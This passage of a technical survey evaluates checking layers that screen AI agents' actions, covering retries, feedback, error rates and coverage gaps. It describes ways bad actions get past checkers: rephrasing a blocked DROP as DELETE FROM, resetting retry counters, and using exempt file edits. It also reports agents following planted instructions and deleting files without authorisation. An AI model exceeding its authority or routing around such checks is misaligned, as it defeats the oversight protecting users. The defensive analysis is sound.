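Blocksworld is an exception that they play down in their summary. Naming the first error raised the success rate to 87%, well above the rate for 15 or even 25 blind attempts. It is also the puzzle that most resembles an agent's work, because the typical error is an action whose precondition doesn't hold. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logical structure, but its actions and conditions have meaningless names. A typical error message is that the "succumb" action needs the "pain" object to be true, and such messages didn't help at all. A plausible explanation is that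 a reason helps when the model can connect it with a fix, which is easier for "the block is not clear" than for "pain is not true".

In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on plans for household tasks, using OpenAI models older than GPT-4. When a simulated agent couldn't carry out a step, the blind method went down the model's list of alternatives until it found one the agent could execute. The other methods prompted the model for a corrective step, with varying amounts of explanation.

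| What the model received | Corrections per plan | Plans the agent could execute | Plans that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 7.67 | 76% | 38.9% |
| "Task failed" | 1.08 | 98% | 41.1% |
| The action that failed | 0.93 | 98% | 42.2% |
| The action and the unmet precondition | 0.72 | 98% | 42.6% |

Naming the precondition cut corrections to less than a tenth of the blind method's, but most of that reduction came from just reporting that the step had failed. The blind method tries to replace the failed step, while a prompt for a corrective step encourages one that prepares for it. For example, a robot that can't walk to the shoes because it is sitting down needs to stand up first, not find another way to walk there.

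The last two columns show that a plan can pass the check after a retry and still fail at the task. The simulator checked preconditions exactly, and nearly every plan ended up executable, but fewer than half accomplished the task. Adding three worked examples of errors and their fixes to the prompt raised the share of correct plans to 47.0%, a larger gain than any of the explanations produced.

The VeriSafe Agent experiment gives the most favourable result for detailed feedback with a current type of agent. Lee and colleagues gave a phone agent 25 long instructions, of which it completed 10 without a checker. They then reran the tasks with different kinds of feedback. When a language model reviewed each action, either before or after execution, the agent completed none of the 15 tasks it had failed. With VeriSafe Agent's rule-based feedback, it completed 9 of them, or 13 when VeriSafe Agent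 could use stored predicates. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the precision of the feedback, since the reviewing model's comments were often misleading.

Some tasks might have succeeded on a second run without any feedback, and the experiment doesn't control for this. But luck probably played a small part, because the reviewing model rescued no tasks. The roadmap is a bigger complication, because an accurate record of progress can rescue a task without any rejection. In one task, the agent had to upvote a Reddit comment, lost track of whether it had done so, and kept switching the vote on and off. It stopped once the roadmap listed the vote as done. The experiment therefore supports rule-based guidance as a whole but doesn't show how much the explanations of rejected actions contributed.

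Small models seem to benefit least from feedback. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied computer-use agents that run on local hardware with limited resources. When one agent, based on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, got stuck in a loop and received written feedback about the repetition, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. When a verifier rejected its claim to have finished, it made the claim again 73.4% of the time, much like the agents in RefineAct's failed retries. In one case, the agent was trying to turn on a switch, and the feedback it generated for itself restated the instruction without suggesting another approach.

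The mixed results suggest matching the feedback to the agent and the error. If a logic checker has identified the missing step, naming it takes little effort and can help a lot. A judge model's long critique is less certain to help because it can be wrong. If an agent has already failed to act on one explanation, changing how it generates candidates is more promising than repeating the explanation more forcefully.

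### Drawing several candidates

CANDID, Lee and Choi's system, makes that change. When a simple rule detects that an agent may be repeating itself, the model checks whether the agent is stuck. If so, it generates four candidate actions from the current screen, with more randomness than usual. A filter merges duplicates and removes malformed actions, claims to have finished, and anything that matches the loop. A single remaining candidate runs directly, and if there are several, the model chooses one.

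In one example, an agent kept pressing the keys for "paste" although the clipboard was empty. One of its other candidate actions was to type the web address directly, so the model could produce a useful action but didn't take it. In the repetitive situations that Lee and Choi examined, all four candidates were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%. However, asking for a single new action often reproduced the old one.

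CANDID handles premature endings in a similar way. When the agent proposes finishing, the model generates four more candidates, and the task ends only if all four also propose finishing. Otherwise the agent must choose an action that continues the work. For a smaller agent, OpenCUA-7B, this raised the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 26.1% to 30.6%, while a majority vote raised it only to 27.2%. The strict rule also made the agent keep working when it should have stopped, and the average number of runs that used up all their steps rose from 19 to 65 out of 361. In the $800 balance example, a single candidate proposing the transfer would stop the agent from finishing correctly.

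With both parts active, the Qwen agent's success rate rose from 35.3% to 38.8%. The best feedback method reached 37.0%, which is only slightly lower given that CANDID's results varied by about a point between runs. Generating several candidates at every step, even when nothing was wrong, lowered the success rate to 23.5%. An intent checker that rejects many good actions could do similar harm.

CANDID's filter looks for repetition and doesn't compare actions with the user's intent. An intent-checking layer could use the same procedure with its own checker as the filter, but it would need a different fallback. CANDID runs the original action if no candidate survives, which is tolerable when the action is merely repetitive but not when the checker has rejected it as a violation. The model also generates the four candidates without being given the reason for the rejection, so it can't use that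 reason to correct the action. Increasing the number of candidates from one to four improved the results, but increasing it to eight added very little.

### Retries select what the checker misses

Every retry gives the agent another chance to propose a good action, and the checker another chance to miss a bad one. Suppose that a share *p* of the agent's candidates is bad, that the checker misses a share *m* of the bad ones, and that it falsely rejects a share *f* of the good ones. Then a share *pm* of all candidates is bad and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is good and passes. If the agent keeps trying until an action passes, the probability that this action is bad is

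P(bad | accepted) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

A checker might miss a quarter of bad actions (*m* = 0.25) and reject one good action in twenty (*f* = 0.05). If 20% of the agent's candidates are bad (*p* = 0.2), 6% of the accepted actions are bad. With the same checker, that share rises to 21% at *p* = 0.5 and 70% at *p* = 0.9. When the agent rarely produces a good candidate, most accepted actions are bad ones that the checker missed.

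The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More retries make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make an accepted action more likely to be right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. They used the limited tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, and much larger test suites to find which accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some weak models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

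A low miss rate alone doesn't prevent this. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own graph colourings, it missed only 6.5% of the wrong ones but rejected 96% of the correct ones. Since 84% of its first answers were wrong, the formula implies that about 89% of the accepted colourings would be wrong. In the experiment, GPT-4's success rate fell from 16% with a single answer to 2% with self-checking. A checker that rejects nearly everything discards the good candidates too, so a loop with retries continues until the checker misses a bad one.

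The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p*, *m* and *f* stay the same throughout. In practice, some steps are much harder than others, and the hard ones are more likely to need retries. Suppose that the agent proposes a bad action 5% of the time on nine steps out of ten, and 90% of the time on the tenth. With the same checker as before, the share of bad actions among those accepted depends on the attempt:

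| Accepted on | Share of accepted actions that are bad |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 4% |
| Second attempt | 18% |
| Third attempt | 51% |

By the third attempt, almost all the easy steps have passed, so most of the remaining ones are hard. Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern in their programming problems, and the drop in DeAction's correction rate from 62% to 41% is consistent with it. An action that passes after two rejections therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes immediately, even though the checker's verdict is the same. A layer could send such an action to a second, different checker or, if the action is hard to undo, ask the user about it.

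The number of worthwhile retries also depends on the mix of easy and hard steps. If every step were equally hard, each attempt would have the same ratio of good to bad acceptances, so either all retries would be worthwhile or none would. With a mix, the ratio worsens with each attempt. In the example, the first retry yields between four and five good actions for every bad one, and the second yields about one. If a bad action does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the first retry is worthwhile but the second isn't. If it does ten times as much harm, neither is.

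In experiments, Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits on the number of attempts. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to returning no program, and a penalty between 0 and 8 to a wrong program that was accepted. Even when computation was treated as free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for weak models with a high penalty it was zero.

A logic checker returns the same verdict for the same action in the same state, so an agent gains nothing by proposing a rejected action again, but a judge model's verdict can change. Lee and colleagues saw their reviewing model object to an action and then accept it when the agent proposed it again. If a judge has a 25% chance of missing a bad action each time, and its verdicts are independent, it has a 58% chance of passing that action at least once in three proposals. A checking layer can prevent this by storing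 verdicts and rejecting exact repeats of rejected actions without consulting the judge, unless the state or the user's instructions have changed.

Feedback changes the probabilities too. It is meant to lower *p*, but it can also raise *m* by revealing what the checker looks for. In the re-enactment of the Replit incident, RefineAct's feedback gives a "destructive pattern" as the reason for the rejection. An agent still trying to empty the table could respond with `DELETE FROM`, which the pattern `DROP` doesn't match. It could do this without trying to deceive anyone, because replacing the rejected command is a natural way to revise. Feedback that mentions the user's prohibition on deleting data gives the agent less reason to look for another command with the same effect. The feedback in the re-enactment also suggests a safe alternative, `ALTER TABLE`, which changes the table's structure without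 deleting it.

### When the retries run out

Whether a layer fails closed or open matters most on hard steps. For *p* = 0.9, the same checker as before, and three independent candidates in all, the outcomes are:

| Policy | Bad action runs | Good action runs | Nothing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Stop at the first rejection | 22.5% | 9.5% | 68.0% |
| Stop after three rejections (fail-closed) | 48.2% | 20.4% | 31.4% |
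| Run the last candidate after three rejections (fail-open) | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% |

On a hard step, failing open adds 31 percentage points of bad actions and only 0.2 points of good ones compared with failing closed, because a candidate that the checker has just rejected is almost certainly bad. This cancels most of the checker's benefit. Failing closed still lets a bad action run 48% of the time, more than twice as often as stopping at the first rejection. On easy steps, the choice between failing open and failing closed hardly matters. At *p* = 0.2, a bad action runs 6.7% of the time with failing open and 6.1% with failing closed, because fewer than one step in a hundred uses up all three attempts.

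RefineAct fails closed for final answers and open for all other actions. Most of the failed retries in the experiment involved final answers, so failing open was probably less common, but it is the dangerous outcome. Batole and colleagues state that an input matching a "reject" pattern, such as `rm -rf /`, must never run. But in their description, these rejections go through the same retry loop, which fails open at the end. Implemented literally, this design would let an agent delete everything on a computer by proposing the command often enough. A layer should at least fail closed for forbidden patterns and irreversible actions.

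VeriSafe Agent's hard check blocks any action that fails it. Its soft check warns the agent but lets the action run if the agent repeats it, so it relies on the agent to reconsider. The small agent in Lee and Choi's study repeated its action in more than half of cases despite feedback, so the warning would often only delay the actions of an agent like that.

The argument for failing open is that the specification may be wrong. If a rule requires a table for 7 PM and the user asked for one before 7 PM, the checker will reject every correct booking, and no number of retries will help. Lee and colleagues didn't see this happen in their evaluation, and they accept the risk because a blocked task does less harm than a wrong payment. Failing open may be better for an action that the user can easily reverse, such as opening a menu.

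The retry limit should also count rejections of the same or similar actions over the whole task. In the pseudocode at the start, the counter returns to zero whenever an action runs, so an agent could have a deletion rejected twice, read a harmless file, and then get all its retries back. If a judge misses a bad action 25% of the time and its errors are independent, it would have a 94% chance of approving that action at least once in ten proposals.

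Stopping partway through a task has its own dangers. Suppose an agent cancels the user's flight and the checker then rejects every replacement the agent tries to book. If the layer stops there, the user has no flight. The report to the user has to include what the agent has already done. A good specification would also require the agent to find an acceptable new flight before it cancels the old one.

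Asking the user is often the best way to resolve a rejection, because only the user can settle whether the action or the specification is wrong. Allowing a few retries first makes this much less of a burden. With the checker above at *p* = 0.2, asking at the first rejection would interrupt 19% of steps, while asking after three rejections would interrupt 0.7%. For irreversible actions, asking at the first rejection is still safer, because the checker could miss a bad action on any retry, and the user is never asked about an action that the checker has passed. The question should include the agent's first and last proposals and the condition that blocked them. A user who sees only the last proposal may approve a workaround without learning what the agent first proposed.

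## How often the check is wrong

To measure a checker's errors, researchers need candidate actions already labeled good or bad. The miss rate is the share of bad actions that the checker passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good actions that it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, replaced the model behind Claude Code's auto mode with a stronger one. Its misses on 24 unauthorised actions fell from 10 to 1, but on a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused to answer every request that reached the second stage of the check, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

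Papers on judge models often report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of bad actions the checker catches, or 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of rejections that were right, and it depends heavily on the proportion of bad actions in the test set.

### Who decides which actions are bad

Three annotators labelled actions for Ning and colleagues and agreed closely, but their guidelines made agreement easier by telling them to prefer the label "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the user's task, and to use "ambiguous" sparingly. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen.

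People agree less when the question is whether the user authorised an action. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 proposed changes to data in simulated office tasks, answering yes, no or unsure. In 28 cases, neither yes nor no had a majority. In 72 of the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark's label. In the remaining six, the benchmark forbade a change that the majority considered authorised.

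Some benchmarks label actions using a fixed rule instead of human judgement. *Ajar* (2026) labels an action as allowed if it moves the world towards the state the task must reach or reads only data the task must read, and labels everything else as denied. A rule like this is consistent, but it can label a harmless extra step as denied. It also can't determine what the user meant when the instruction doesn't make that clear, and that limitation matters a great deal for auto mode.

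### DeAction, Task Shield and InferAct on the same actions

Ning and colleagues' dataset, MisActBench, contains 2,264 labelled actions from 558 runs. Of these actions, 1,000 are misaligned. In 562 of the misaligned actions, the agent followed a planted instruction. Another 210 were harmful mistakes of the agent's own, and 228 were irrelevant to the task.

Bad actions are this common because the researchers deliberately gathered them. They ran agents on tasks with planted instructions and kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded. The runs they collected also contained 158 misaligned actions that no attack had caused. Only about a sixth of those were harmful, so the researchers added more examples by inserting harmful detours into ordinary runs.

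They tested DeAction, Task Shield and InferAct with four judge models. The false rejection rates below follow from the published precision and recall and the numbers of good and bad actions:

| Checker | Judge model | Precision | Recall | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.1% | 63.3% | 12% |
| DeAction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 74.0% | 8% |
| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Instant | 73.4% | 86.4% | 25% |
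| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | 7% |
| Task Shield | Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.6% | 69.0% | 53% |
| Task Shield | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | 75.8% | 41% |
| Task Shield | GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4% | 88.8% | 66% |
| Task Shield | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| InferAct | Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.1% | 89.0% | 79% |
| InferAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 96.0% | 81% |
| InferAct | GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4% | 87.3% | 65% |
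| InferAct | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |

InferAct caught 96% of the bad actions in its test, but only 48% of the actions it rejected were bad. Since 44% of all the actions in the test were bad, a checker that rejected every action would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 44%. DeAction was clearly better at telling good actions from bad ones, although its rivals were not designed to judge single clicks.

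The choice of judge model changed the balance between DeAction's two kinds of error. With GPT-5.1 Instant, DeAction missed 14% of the bad actions and blocked a quarter of the good ones. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it missed 23% and blocked 7%.

DeAction caught 89.9% of the actions that followed planted instructions, 73.8% of the harmful mistakes and 67.7% of the irrelevant actions. These figures imply an overall recall of about 81%, which matches none of the four DeAction runs in the table, so the ranking of the three categories is more useful than the exact percentages. Ning and colleagues explain that planted instructions leave visible clues, while irrelevant actions are often subtle. A missed irrelevant action usually does the least damage because it mostly wastes time. It is more worrying that DeAction missed about a quarter of the harmful mistakes.

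### When bad actions are rare

In ordinary use, far fewer than 44% of an agent's actions are likely to be bad. Suppose the share is 2% and DeAction performs as it did in its best test, catching 76.8% of bad actions and rejecting 6.8% of good ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it would catch about 15 of the 20 bad ones and reject about 67 of the 980 good ones. Only about one in five of these 82 rejections would be correct, compared with nine in ten in the test.

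The error rates are the same in every row of the next table, and only the share of bad actions changes:

| Share of actions that are bad | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|
| 44% (MisActBench) | 90% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% |

False rejections also add up over a task. If the checker blocks 6.8% of good actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in a task of 20 good steps is

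1 − (1 − 0.068)²⁰ ≈ 0.76.

About three tasks in four would have at least one false rejection. Real errors probably cluster, because a judge that misreads a menu once may misread it again when the agent retries. The average would then still be 1.4 false rejections per task, but they would be concentrated in fewer tasks.

The 2% is an assumption, and the true share depends on the agent, the task and what counts as a bad action. As a rough comparison, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of delegated tasks in a benchmark that put them under pressure to do so. If each task had 20 steps and each failure involved one bad action, about 1% of actions would be bad. Counting irrelevant clicks as bad would raise that share.

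DeAction's false rejection rate in ordinary work may also differ from its rate on MisActBench. The benchmark leaves out some of the easiest good actions, such as waiting, and takes many of the others from runs with deceptive text on the screen. DeAction with GPT-5.1 Instant had a false rejection rate of 25% on the benchmark, whereas in live runs on ordinary tasks it flagged 15.9% of all steps. Even if 5% of all steps in the live runs had been bad and DeAction had caught every one, it would still have flagged more than a tenth of the good steps.

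### VeriSafe Agent's test on whole instructions

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 phone instructions, each paired with a sequence of actions. In half the pairs, the actions carried out the instruction correctly. The researchers made the other half by keeping the actions and changing a detail of the instruction, such as asking for newly released books when the actions look up top-selling ones. VeriSafe Agent should accept the original pairs and reject the altered ones.

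The check wrongly rejected 4 of 150 correct runs (2.7%) and missed 1 of 150 wrong ones (0.7%). These results used stored predicates, which Lee and colleagues assumed were available. Without them, errors rose from 5 to 17 out of 300 runs, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.3%.

VeriSafe Agent's rates are per instruction, while DeAction's are per action. The correct runs averaged about eight steps, and at DeAction's best false rejection rate, 43% of eight-step tasks would have at least one false rejection. VeriSafe Agent's false rejection rate of 2.7% is far lower, although the two systems faced different tasks. An even split of right and wrong is also more realistic for whole tasks than for single actions. For example, the phone agent without a checker failed 15 times on the hardest 25 instructions.

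On those hard instructions, a language model that reviewed actions before execution had a false positive rate of 60%. The runs averaged 19 steps, so if the model judged each step independently, a false rejection rate of just under 5% per step would produce that figure. VeriSafe Agent largely avoids this accumulation of errors because it interprets the instruction only once.

The researchers had annotated the apps' screens by hand, which made VeriSafe Agent's work easier. The results therefore show how well the translation and the rules work when the app is described well. A developer who forgot a state or reported a wrong value would cause more errors. The altered requests also differ from the originals in details the user specified, so the test provides little evidence about harmful extra actions, such as deleting a file that the request never mentioned.

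### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic's description of Claude Code's auto mode includes its error rates. Anthropic measured false rejections on employees' real tool calls. It measured wrongly allowed actions on two other sets. One contained overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, and the other contained artificial attempts to leak data.

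| | False rejections, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false rejections, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 overeager actions, of which the check missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so that stage's 6.6% is probably somewhat optimistic.

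Auto mode's low false rejection rate makes a large difference when bad actions are rare. If 2% of actions were bad, about 81% of auto mode's rejections would be right, compared with 19% of DeAction's, though the two systems judge different kinds of action. If only 0.1% of actions were bad, auto mode's figure would fall to 17%.

Newer figures from Anthropic, published in August 2026, cover only misses. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 11%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

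Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic. The classifier may catch more deliberate attacks without catching many more of the overeager actions behind the 17%, which usually look like reasonable attempts to help.

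Independent tests on ambiguous requests produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The agent attempted 253 changes. Auto mode blocked 20% of the authorised changes and let through 81% of the unauthorised ones, partly because many changes were file edits, which it doesn't check. Among the 160 actions that reached its classifier, it still let through 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

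Ji and colleagues stress that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose tasks on the boundary of what the user had authorised. Most routine coding is probably far from that boundary.

Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in November 2026 to find out why checkers fail on them. They tested auto mode and the equivalent checkers in two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In live runs, auto mode missed 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's checker missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Auto mode blocked unauthorised actions only slightly more often than authorised ones, and the other two did so slightly less often, but all three of these differences could have been due to chance.

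The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but this rule wasn't in the request. When the agent tried to delete another person's file, the checker allowed it.

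Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request specifying the environment, the owner and usually the piece of software that the task covered. The checkers judged the recorded actions again, with and without this statement of scope:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False rejections, original request | False rejections, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
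| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, which wouldn't happen if the checker had only become stricter or more lenient. So much of what looked like bad judgement came from gaps in the specification. The improvement is close to a best case, because the researchers took the statements from the benchmark's own answers, and real users would leave things out. The results also varied between runs. Auto mode judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times on the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

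### Choosing how strict the check should be

Suppose that a judge gives a probability *q* that an action is bad, that a miss costs *M*, and that a false rejection costs *F*. Passing the action then costs *qM* on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − *q*)*F*. The layer should reject the action if

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a needless retry costs 50 cents in time and computation, and a wrong payment costs $500, the layer should reject any payment with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. That would stop almost every payment, so asking the user makes more sense. If a mistaken click on a menu also costs 50 cents, the threshold for clicks is 50%, so a single threshold for all actions would be wrong for payments, clicks or both.

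The probability also has to reflect how common bad actions are where the judge is used. If a judge's probabilities are accurate on MisActBench but it is used where 2% of actions are bad, an action it rates 90% likely to be bad has only a 19% chance of being bad.

Many judges answer only yes or no, but a designer can still make them stricter by changing the prompt, as Anthropic did with auto mode's first stage, or by dropping a stage. On a sample of 566 actions from MisActBench, DeAction's fast check alone caught 86.7% of the bad actions and blocked 27% of the good ones. Both stages together caught 75.1% and blocked 9.6%. If 2% of actions were bad, using the fast check alone would catch about two more bad actions per thousand and block 170 more good ones. It would be the better choice only if a miss did more than about 73 times as much harm as a false rejection. With the sample's own mix of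 good and bad actions, that threshold is only 2 times, so a designer who tuned the checker on the benchmark without correcting for the different mix would make it far too strict.

A checker shouldn't override a limit the user has stated just because breaking it would do little harm. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. Weighing the harm is reasonable when the user's wishes are unclear, but here the request had excluded those targets.

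### Trying the check without enforcing it

Error rates vary so much with the work that an organisation needs its own figures before relying on a checker. It can get them from a trial run in which the checker judges every candidate action and the layer records the verdict but lets the action go ahead. Because the checker blocks nothing during the trial, existing safeguards such as approval prompts or an isolated test environment have to stay in place.

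People then label a sample of the actions. Labelling the rejections shows how many were correct, which counting them doesn't. For example, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial by auto mode, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But if the false rejection rate were 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls would include a denial even if the agent never did anything wrong.

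Misses take more work to find because they are scattered among the actions that passed. At DeAction's best error rates, and with 2% of actions bad, about one passed action in 200 would be a miss, so reviewers would have to label about 2,000 passed actions to find ten. They can save time by labelling a larger share of the deletions, payments and messages, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling when they calculate the overall rate. They can also plant known bad actions, but real mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones.

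After the trial, an organisation can use its log to compare prompts, models and thresholds, if it has also stored the request, the history and any other information the checker received. Yang and colleagues recorded each action and verdict, then submitted the actions to other checkers without executing them, and nine models judged the same 227 actions. The organisation should choose the threshold on one part of the log and measure the error rates on another, since a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it.

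A trial run can't show how the agent responds to a rejection, because the agent never receives one. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the agent sometimes retried a blocked command on one target at a time, which raised the number of false rejections. To observe such responses safely, an organisation could first enforce the check only for kinds of action where most of the logged rejections were right, and keep logging its verdicts on everything else.

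## Which actions and harms the check can see

Most of the error rates above describe how well a checker judges the actions it receives. A bad action can also get through because it never reaches the checker, because the checker can't determine what it will do, or because the specification doesn't mention the harm. Designers have to look for each of these gaps separately. For example, a better rule about deletions has no effect on a deletion that bypasses the checker.

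### Which actions reach the checker

The most thorough approach is to check every action. DeAction does this for clicks and keystrokes, and Google's policies do it for tool calls. InferAct checks only the actions on a list that Fang and colleagues drew up by hand for each of their test environments. The list for online shopping has a single entry, clicking "Buy Now". The list for household tasks includes declaring the task complete, as well as cleaning, heating and cooling objects, which can change them permanently. Fang and colleagues argue that checking every step would restrict the exploration an agent needs and take too much computation.

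A short list also means fewer false rejections. At DeAction's best rate, judging only two critical steps would cut the share of 20-step tasks with at least one false rejection from about 75% to 13%. However, mistakes are found later, and the list has to be complete. A person can go through every kind of action in Fang and colleagues' environments because there are only a few, but this is impossible for a shell, where the agent can write and run new programs.

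VeriSafe Agent relies on the agent to flag its own critical actions, so any it fails to flag skip the hard check. Claude Code's auto mode decides which actions to check mainly by tool. It exempts file edits within the project because, Anthropic explains, developers can review them through version control. Users can also exempt specific commands. When auto mode starts, it suspends exemptions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for Python, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such exemptions is bound to be incomplete.

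Ji and colleagues measured how many unauthorised changes the exemption for edits can let through. In their tests, the agent sometimes couldn't find the program for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, so it edited the project file that listed the jobs or objects. The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 were unauthorised. It made 93 of the changes through exempt edits, including 51 of the unauthorised ones. Only the other 91 unauthorised changes reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have caught no more than 64% of the 142.

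If a share *k* of bad actions reaches the checker, and the checker misses a share *m* of those, the layer catches *k*(1 − *m*) of all bad actions. Here *k* was 0.64 and *m* was 0.70, so auto mode caught 19%. Ordinary projects probably contain far fewer files that control live systems. But where they exist, version control offers limited protection, because restoring a file doesn't undo what a system did after reading it.

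Exemptions like this now affect more people because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has become the default on every plan. A project's own settings files can't turn on auto mode or turn off permission checks, which protects users who open a project that someone else wrote.

What Google's check covers depends on how a company connects its agents. Pogorelec reports that the check doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it generates them. Google Cloud therefore requires agents to call their models without streaming. Administrators also have to list the types of model request that the gateway should forward to the judge, and a type they forget would presumably go unchecked. Google Cloud also explains that a rule attached to one tool applies only to that tool. A limit on the refund tool would not stop the agent from using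 a different tool to give the same amount as store credit.

### How much each check covers

A designer also has to decide what counts as one action. A single click or keystroke may mean little, so checking the whole form before the agent submits it is often better, as with the delivery address above. This works only if nothing takes effect earlier. If a website saves each field as the agent fills it in, the address has already changed by the time the agent submits the form.

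An agent can join several shell commands into one line. For example, `cd build && rm -rf *` moves to the folder `build` and deletes its contents. A checker that judged the two commands separately would receive `rm -rf *` without the name of the folder it applied to. Auto mode treats the whole chain as one action, so a single bad command also blocks the harmless ones joined to it, but the agent can propose those again.

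Scripts are harder to check because the agent can write one and run it later. The command `python cleanup.py` doesn't show what the script deletes. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate the script's contents, which it can find in the agent's earlier tool calls if the agent wrote the script during the session. If the script was already in the project, the agent would normally see its text in a tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive.

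### Which effects the checker can predict

Even the complete command may not be enough for a checker to determine its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The effect of `clean` depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. It could delete only the build files, or also the source code and its history. A judge that receives only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

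The system Caper determines what a command does by running it. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command with the network switched off, and holds back the output. A judge model then receives a short report of which files the command changed, which protected files it read, and which connections it attempted. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

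Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool from the project deleted or overwrote a file that it had no reason to touch. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. With no check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and with auto mode 62.7% did. Caper's judge did much better, but its results depended on the information it received:

| Information given to the judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
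|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, so observation was not clearly safer than prediction, but it almost eliminated false rejections. A prediction did not settle whether a command was harmful, and the judge blocked most commands that might have been. But observation did not make up for a weak judge. With a weaker model as the judge, false rejections fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, while harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

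These tasks were also unusually easy to judge once the effects were known, because losing the file was always wrong. Given the report and the command but not the user's request, the judge let only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked none of the twins. In ordinary work, the same deletion may be what the user asked for. On a more varied set of 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no check.

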